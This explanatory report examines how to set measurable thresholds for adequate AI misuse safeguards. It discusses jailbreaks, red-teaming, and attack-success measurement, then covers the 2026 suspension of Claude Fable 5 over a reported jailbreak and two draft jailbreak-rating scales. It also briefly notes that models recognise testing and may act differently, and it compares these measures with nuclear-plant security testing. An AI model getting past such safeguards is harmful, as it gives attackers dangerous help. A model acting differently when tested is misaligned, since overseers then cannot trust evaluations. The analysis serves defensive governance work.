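# Defining a measurable threshold for adequate safeguards on advanced AI systems

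## What a threshold for adequate safeguards has to specify

Companies that build advanced AI models (the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and software agents) usually test a new model before release to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a power company's network. If it could, they add safeguards. Whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards is a separate question from whether its safeguards are adequate.

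Researchers have published many tests of whether a model is dangerous, including exam questions, hacking exercises, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. There is mostly no agreed test of whether safeguards are adequate, and rarely a stated passing result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes existing safeguard evaluations as a "patchwork of evidence" that is often hard to connect to real decisions. One likely reason, given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. An evaluator can test an ability with just the model and a task, but testing whether safeguards are adequate also requires some idea of who will attack them, how hard the attackers will try, and how much harm is tolerable if they succeed.

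### The vocabulary

To illustrate the terms, suppose a company has trained a model that can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus.

A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. The company might train the model to refuse questions about the virus, filter its answers, monitor accounts, or limit access to vetted biologists. It might also secure the files that hold the *model weights*, the trained numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter.

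The company adds safeguards because the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that makes stronger safeguards necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such threshold in OpenAI's policy, called "High", which covers models that could make known routes to severe harm easier. A capability threshold doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be. The company also needs a *sufficiency threshold*, the minimum level of protection that counts as adequate for a given decision, for instance "we release the model if no tester gets the full recipe within 100 hours". That number should be based on a *risk tolerance*, the amount of expected harm that a decision-maker has declared acceptable, such as one death per decade from misuse of the model.

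The *assumed adversary* is the attacker whom the safeguards have to withstand, described by skill, money, time and access. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, which is very different from assuming a state laboratory. Either attacker might look for a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, such as putting a forbidden question in Morse code, though many current models resist that trick. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests within a domain. For example, one fixed preamble might get a straight answer to nearly any question about the virus. Growing a virus raises dozens of questions, so a universal jailbreak helps an attacker far more than one that unlocks a single answer. To find jailbreaks early, the company does *red-teaming*, which means having people or programs try to defeat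 the safeguards. It might pay ten outsiders to attack the filter for a month.

*Uplift* is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model, compared with a *baseline* of the other tools and models available. If beginners with a search engine complete 10% of the laboratory steps and beginners with the model complete 35%, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the baseline is instead a rival's freely downloadable model, the uplift may fall to zero. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For example, a developer might use the red team's results to argue that beginners who use the public website will not get enough help to matter.

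### The parts of a usable threshold

A usable sufficiency threshold specifies seven things: the harm to prevent, the quantity to measure, the passing value, the assumed adversary (if any), the test procedure, the person or body that decides, and when to revise the passing value. The invented company could specify them as follows.

- Harm: an attack with the virus that causes mass casualties.
- Quantity: the hours that hired testers need to find a universal jailbreak.
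- Passing value: at least 100 hours for every tester.
- Assumed adversary: a lone novice with less than $30,000.
- Test procedure: ten testers attack the release version for six weeks, and biologists grade the answers they extract.
- Who decides: a safety officer outside the product team.
- Revision: every six months, and whenever someone publishes a new class of jailbreak.

Existing policies fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and the policies often rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The benchmark behind the study pairs two kinds of indicator, so that when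 a measure of danger reaches a set value, a measure of control must reach a matching one. A risk model should then explain why this match keeps the remaining risk within tolerance. Few companies have linked danger and control in this way. A hypothetical company that combined the best practice of all twelve would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest such figure in the study's four areas. These scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more in practice.

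A passing value needs a recorded justification as well as a unit. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She found no rigorous justification for drawing the line there rather than at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and she warned that a developer could argue for a higher figure to place its own system in a lower risk class.

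Who decides whether safeguards are adequate is just as unsettled. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for significant actions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say. This has begun to matter in law because California's SB-53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own published policy. However, what counts as a violation remains unclear, and vague commitments are hard to violate.

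Protection that was adequate at launch may weaken as more people attack it, so Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer keep red-teaming after release and correct the deployment within about a month of spotting a rising risk (they call the month an arbitrary placeholder). Revisions can also weaken safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened from one version of a policy to the next with no clear justification. Setting the rules for revision in advance makes it easier to tell whether a change is a justified update or a weakened commitment.

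### Five kinds of threshold

Two thresholds can have all seven parts and still measure quite different things. Most proposals fall under one of five kinds.

| Kind of threshold | The safeguards pass if | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | expected harm per year stays below a stated amount | Misuse of the model causes less than one expected death a year. |
| Limit on attack cost | defeating them takes at least a stated number of hours or dollars | Skilled testers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. |
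| Resistance to a named attacker | an attacker of a described type fails | A lone novice with less than $30,000 cannot extract a working recipe for the virus. |
| Comparison with a baseline | the protected model is no worse than what exists | Beginners get no more help from the model than from the best freely downloadable one. |
| Conformity with known good practice | the developer has taken the steps that competent developers take | The model blocks every jailbreak on a published list. |

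A limit on risk comes closest to what people care about, but it involves the most guesswork. In Clymer and colleagues' argument, the developer claims that expected harm stays below a threshold T. To support that claim, the developer has to estimate how long attackers would persist and how their chances of success grow with time, and some of these estimates come from surveying experts. A threshold based on the effort an attack requires avoids most of this guesswork, because a developer can time its testers directly. But the developer can't tell from the hours alone how many people would be willing to spend them. Specifying an attacker lets the developer compare the required effort with the time and money that attacker has. The threshold then depends on the choice of attacker, because a safeguard that stops a novice may do nothing against a trained virologist.

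Comparison with a baseline appeals to companies because it holds them responsible only for the harm they add. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers describe their risk tolerance this way. But the baseline moves. If each company measures itself against its competitors, as several do, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening.

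Conformity with good practice is probably the easiest to check. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a minimal standard of this kind, which requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Several leading models did not yet meet it. Passing gives little assurance about attacks outside that set.

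The same filter can pass or fail depending on the test, as an invented example shows. Testers take an average of 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak for a company's filter. If the company requires an average of 100 hours, the filter passes. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can post it on a forum for anyone to use. The company estimates a 5% chance per year of that happening, a 1 in 500 chance that a reader then carries out an attack, and 100,000 deaths from an attack. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 10 deaths a year, so the filter fails a limit of one expected death a year by a factor of ten. If an unfiltered model with the same abilities is already free to download, however, most of those deaths would be expected anyway, and the filter passes a comparison with that baseline. A company that says only that its safeguards are "sufficient" could be referring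 to any of these three tests.

### What "measurable" means

A threshold is measurable if different testers get the same result, if the number tracks the harm, and if the safeguards could fail.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on the verdict. Red-teaming often doesn't meet this standard. Bengio and colleagues report that its outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

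Even a simple percentage can hide such choices. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. Because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, this rate depends on how many tries the tester allows. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with p = 0.01 and K = 392, where the result is 98%. A safeguard like this would meet a rule that "fewer than 5% of attacks may succeed" if the tester allowed one try, but not if the tester allowed 392. The number 392 comes from a published study that rated one jailbreaking method above another, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The study counted the best of 392 answers for the first method and the only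 answer for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. The model complied at least once on 83% of the requests.

A measurement must also be valid, meaning that the number reflects the thing it stands for. If a harmful answer were defined as any that contains the word "hibiscus", an example from the same paper, every laboratory would get identical results, but the results would be useless. Validity problems also occur in real tests. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the set's ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

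Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack has worked, distort the measured success rate in a less obvious way. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. These figures imply t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second. Any pass mark between 46% and 60% would pass the first system and fail the second, even though they are equally easy to attack.

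It is easy to write a threshold that a company cannot fail. "Our red team found no universal jailbreak" is a threshold only if the company decides beforehand how much effort the red team will make; otherwise it can pass by searching less. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when a red team had little access or few resources. A promise to "develop" suitable protections is weaker still, since no test result could contradict it.

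### Evidence from real use

Measurements before release would be easier to trust if field data confirmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, which covers evidence published before December 2025, finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses. It also finds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The available evidence suggests that safeguards are improving from a poor starting level. Developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show a falling success rate for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, but the success rate within ten attempts remained relatively high. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Tests before release have also become less dependable, because models more often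 recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantified reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will not behave in a specific harmful way.

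## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, went off the market for more than two weeks because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the model's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic thought they were the strongest it had ever built, but the government thought a reported jailbreak made the model a threat to national security. Neither side had a written test that could settle the question. Later that year, the industry produced two draft scales for rating jailbreaks.

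### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with several layers of protection. One of the most important is a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests or answers that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the episode, rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

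Late on 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials tried for hours the next morning to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not provide details of the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

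The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a set of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

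### What the government objected to

The public learned the government's reasons mostly from unnamed officials. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. He did cite his legal powers, and a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identifies two. One covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach a hostile country's military intelligence. Both concern what a technology is and who might get it, and neither includes a way to judge a filter.

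The officials who spoke complained as much about Anthropic's conduct as about its safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official making a similar complaint. Another official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first harden its own systems. This requirement sets a capability threshold but does not specify what safeguards would be adequate.

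Accounts of what Amazon found also differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the directive, described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. By 30 June, Anthropic had added that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Mondaq, summarising press reports, describes a more serious concern that the bypass made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working attack code.

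Anthropic is the only source for several of the most important facts. The company says it tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. It says every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls.

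Anthropic did not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how far it varied the technique. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model gives too little detail to help an attacker. That may well be right, but the percentage doesn't measure how much detail the model gives.

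Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not an independent reviewer. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that he saw no evidence of Fable 5 doing anything that other public models can't. He organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The think tank CNAS was more cautious. Two weeks after the directive, its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested and noted that the administration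 had attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

### Three tests of adequacy

The two sides disagreed about the facts, but they also seem to have had different tests in mind.

The strictest rule is that nobody should be able to get past the safeguards at all. No official publicly defended this rule. Anthropic inferred it from the directive and objected that it would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new. Still, there is a decent case for something close to it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself would not release openly. When someone finds a jailbreak, nobody knows at first how much it could unlock, and a limited jailbreak can quickly be extended. Citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government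 testing body, built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. An official with one day to decide might reasonably treat a limited jailbreak as a sign of a more serious weakness.

No current model would pass under this rule. A classifier learns from examples where to draw the line between harmless and harmful requests, and CNAS points out that this line is always approximate, so some harmful requests will be classified as harmless. The government did not hold to the rule either, since it lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that it expected people to find more. The standard the government accepted looks more like a requirement that a developer promptly close any gap it hears about. That would fit the complaint about seriousness, but it measures how fast the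 developer responds, so a weak safeguard could pass if its developer fixed reported gaps quickly.

Anthropic preferred to be judged on whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak. On 12 June it said that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding one. The case for this test is that a serious cyberattack takes many steps, such as gaining access and moving between machines, and a narrow jailbreak may unlock only one of them. A developer can also carry out a search for universal jailbreaks and estimate its cost.

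One problem with it is that "universal" has no fixed meaning. CNAS uses the word for text that works across many requests, potentially in unrelated domains. FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The result also depends on the search. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. Some narrow jailbreaks could also do great damage, for example by revealing one unknown flaw in software that millions of companies run.

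Stamos and the other signatories used a third test, whether the bypass gave people anything they could not get from other public models. On this view, it does not matter whether Fable 5 "broke" if an attacker could have got the same answer from GPT-5.5. Security staff need that answer too. Moussouris told Axios that AI models have to help defenders in this way, or defence will not keep pace with attack.

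Anthropic's evidence for passing this test is weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described in June used only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If many models can find those vulnerabilities, they were easy to find, and the comparisons don't show what Fable 5 would have found with the same technique in harder code. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on difficult targets and compare Fable 5's success rate with those of weaker models.

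### The price in harmless requests

Any of these tests is easier to pass if the filter blocks more. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then tends to get answers to harmless requests rather than dangerous ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, and many users complained. The classifier that ended the suspension flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

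Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but an invented example shows how many more harmless requests a stricter filter can block. Suppose a coding assistant gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The old filter catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000. The new filter catches 99 and wrongly blocks 2%, or about 20,000. It therefore stops four more harmful requests a day but blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones. That is well worth doing if each of the four would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it prevents almost no harm if they were requests for help that any other model gives.

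Blocking a request to Fable 5 burdens users less than a plain refusal would, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It may also do less to prevent misuse, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a blocked user can still get much the same help.

Withdrawing the model also hurt defenders. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argue that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an earlier report from the industry's joint safety body, holds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risk. None of the three tests limits how many harmless requests a model may block, so a model that refused every question about computers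 would pass all three.

### What a developer had to show

Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy, thought the real problem was that no requirement had been stated. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published with a note that it was not OpenAI's view, he argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a standard.

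The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was supposed to organise these decisions through a voluntary arrangement in which developers work with the government on the release of their most advanced models. Ball had argued from the start that the order would operate as compulsory pre-approval, and he saw the Fable 5 directive as proof. The directive is only indirect evidence, because its legal basis was export law and not the order. A launch on 26 June supports his argument better. The developer limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, and no directive was needed. Mondaq does not name the developer, but Ball identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One person familiar with the events had already described the outcome to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

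Ball's forecast of constant refusal was too pessimistic, at least for Fable 5, since the government approved its return within days of his writing. His complaint about the missing requirement is better supported. When Lutnick let trusted partners back into Mythos 5, he wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but he does not say what made them appropriate in the passages quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Four days later he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, again without giving a measure, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Another developer could not learn from either statement how to pass. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on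 LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

Ball did not think officials could fix this simply by writing a standard. He agreed that the dangers were real and that a cautious first release was probably wise. But he argued that developers learn what good safeguards look like by watching large numbers of people use their models, and that keeping a model from the public prevents them from gathering the evidence a standard would need. His argument is persuasive for the rate of harmless requests blocked, which shows up quickly in ordinary use, but less so for rare and severe misuse, where a developer might learn of a failure only after the damage is done.

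Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also promised to help write a shared standard, and started with a way to rate jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes.

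- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the output mixes good answers with bad ones that only an expert could tell apart, the score drops.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
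- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The skill in question here is skill with language models; skill at hacking belongs under capability gain.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

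The scorer adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

The scorer can then use judgment to raise the level, but never to lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a severe flaw in widely used software, because there is no quick fix, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. The ban on lowering the level addresses a conflict of interest, since the developer would often be scoring failures of its own product and might be tempted to understate them. Allowing the scorer to raise the level makes up for a gap in the sum, where a jailbreak that exposed one disastrous flaw would score low on breadth.

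Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the finding would have been serious. If someone got a present-day model to find the same flaw, the finding would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it and the model adds nothing to that baseline.

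This also shows a limit of the rule against lowering scores. The rule restrains whoever is scoring on a given day, but a later assessment can still start lower because better tools have come out in the meantime.

By Anthropic's account of the June episode, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and would therefore be rated CJS-0. Anthropic thus proposed a scale on which the finding that led the government to shut down its model counts for very little. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer measure capability gain, though it doesn't make the scale wrong, and Moussouris and Stamos had reached much the same view of the finding without it. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. The four axes CNAS proposes include one that Anthropic's lack, *depth*, which measures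 whether the jailbreak lasts through a long task or only a single exchange.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later released version 1.0 of an industry-wide Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware), the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

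The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely someone is to use it. The scorer combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, being easy to use or find does not raise its rating. A very large gain presumably keeps the rating up even when the technique is narrow or hard to find.

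Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that gets a model to write working break-in code for one brand of office router. Other public models can spot the same flaws, but their code usually fails. The jailbreak is a clear improvement on what exists but doesn't unlock everything the model can do, so capability gain might be 2. It works on several routers but only for this kind of task, so scope is 1. Users have to correct the model once or twice, which suggests 2 for ease of deployment. The researcher needed a week and an ordinary account, which suggests 1 for ease of discovery. The framework defines the ends of each range fairly clearly, but scorers might well disagree about the middle.

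| Score, 0 to 3 | When the researcher finds it | After someone posts it online | After a rival releases a model that writes the code for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain sum, out of 12 | 6 | 8 | No gain, so the rest no longer counts |

The rating rises when the technique becomes public, as it should. But it drops sharply when the rival releases its model, even though the routers are then in more danger than before. The Forum does say that a jailbreak rated zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

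Tom's Hardware calls the two scales strikingly similar, and Anthropic's draft would treat the router finding in much the same way. The scales differ at the top of the capability-gain axis. Anthropic gives its highest score to output that matches or greatly accelerates an expert, which reflects more about how dangerous the result is. The Forum gives its highest score to a jailbroken model that performs about as well as it would without safeguards, so its score reflects more about how completely the safeguard failed.

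### From a rating to a verdict

Both scales rate one finding at a time, so neither is a sufficiency threshold. A safeguard with a single CJS-3 on record may be stronger than one with no findings, if thousands of people have attacked the first and nobody has attacked the second. Judging the whole safeguard also requires knowing how hard people have searched for jailbreaks, how often they find one, and how long each one keeps working.

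A rating could still form part of a threshold. For example, a regulator might require that no jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above go unfixed for more than 48 hours, and that outside testers spend at least 1,000 hours a month looking for new ones. Anthropic has not proposed anything like this. For the most severe class of jailbreak, which might include one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations immediately. It doesn't name a level at which it would withdraw the model, although withdrawal was the decision in dispute in June.

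The moving baseline is harder to fix, because it lets the standard loosen as the field advances. For example, a scorer might rate the hacking ability of the best public model at 100 and count anything within 5% of the best available model as no gain. If each new release is 5% more capable than the last and its safeguards don't restrict any of that ability, then after 15 releases the public has access to an ability of 100 × 1.05^15, or about 208. Every one of those releases would have been scored as no gain. Fable 5's classifiers also use a moving baseline. Anthropic aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so the classifiers have less to block as those models improve.

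Defenders of the moving baseline reply that blocking what anyone can already get protects nobody. This is hard to answer when a developer is deciding alone. FAR.AI similarly observes in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that safety requires safeguards at every company. Restraint by all developers together would achieve a good deal, even though each can truthfully say that its own would achieve nothing. Defenders also assume that the alternatives are equally cheap, quick and reliable, which a list of models that "could" find the same flaw doesn't establish.

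Whether a lower rating reflects a lower risk also depends on why the baseline moved. Log4Shell became less dangerous to rediscover because defenders learned about it and could detect and repair it, so a lower rating reflects a lower risk. In the router example, the rating fell because another company released a more dangerous product, and nobody had repaired anything. Both scales would record the two changes in the same way. To separate them, a scorer could report capability gain twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools of a fixed date. The difference would show how far the baseline had moved, but someone would still have to find out how much of that change defenders had offset.

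## Nuclear plants: protection against a defined attacker

When the US government withdrew Fable 5, it had not said which attackers the model's safeguards had to stop. US nuclear security regulation starts by specifying the attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, keeps an official description, called the *design basis threat*, of the attackers every plant must be ready for. A plant's owner plans its fences, alarms and guards around this description, and the NRC then sends in a team to play the attackers.

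The NRC also specifies the harm to prevent. For power plants it is *radiological sabotage*, deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation. A second description, of thieves, applies to sites that hold material usable in a nuclear weapon. Accidents fall under separate rules, some with numerical limits on risk.

### The public description and the secret one

The government publishes a general description of the attackers in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, part of the online edition of its regulations. The attackers are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to pick out the equipment they need to reach. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, can arrive by land or water, and may attack as one group or several groups from different sides. An insider may help them by passing on information or joining the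 violence. The plant must also be ready for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyber attack.

The regulation does not give the number of attackers, the exact weapons or the size of the bombs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps these details in separate documents that only people with clearance and a need to know may read. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC rule that set most of the current wording, explains that the details come largely from intelligence and that publishing them would compromise security. For example, an attacker who knew how many people a plant was required to defend against could bring more.

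Secrecy makes the standard hard for outsiders to check. The NRC can change the secret documents without public comment as long as the new details fit the general wording, which some critics called secret rulemaking. The NRC replied that the documents are only guidance, and that people could comment on the number of attackers without knowing the current number. But the mock attackers use the secret number, so it strongly affects whether a plant passes. In 2006 the NRC also withheld the results of its mock attacks, so people living near a plant could not check either the assumed attacker or how the plant performed.

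### From a description to a pass or fail

An owner needs an NRC-approved security plan to run a plant. The plan sets out the site's layout, the minimum number of guards and how they would respond to each kind of attack in the description. Inspectors visit regularly to check that the owner follows the plan, but the main test of whether the plan works is a *force-on-force* exercise, or mock attack.

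*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how these exercises worked at the time. A professional team tried to reach a *target set*, the smallest group of equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The team could use only the number of attackers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Both sides used laser equipment in place of live fire, and referees followed every participant. An inspection typically consisted of three mock attacks over three days, and the NRC planned to inspect each site every three years.

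To pass, the guards have to keep the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. They don't have to defeat the attackers, because that could require offensive tactics that private guards can't legally use.

Security engineers' standard formula for a site's effectiveness against a given attacker is E = I × D, where I is the probability that guards interrupt the attack in time and D is the probability that they then stop it. GAO describes an effective system as one with early detection, enough delay for guards to reach their positions, and a force able to respond. Detection and delay mostly determine I, and the strength of the force mostly determines D.

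Suppose a hypothetical plant detects 95% of attacks early enough to matter, and its guards then get into position in time in 90% of those cases. I is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. If the guards stop 80% of the attacks they interrupt, D is 0.80 and E is 0.855 × 0.80, or about 0.68. With a pass mark of 0.80, the plant fails. Sensors that raised early detection to 99% would raise E only to 0.71, but training that raised D to 0.95 would raise E to 0.81, enough to pass. Now suppose the guards have had that training, and the regulator adds attackers to the description, which lowers D from 0.95 to 0.70. E falls to 0.60 and the plant fails again, although nothing at the plant has changed.

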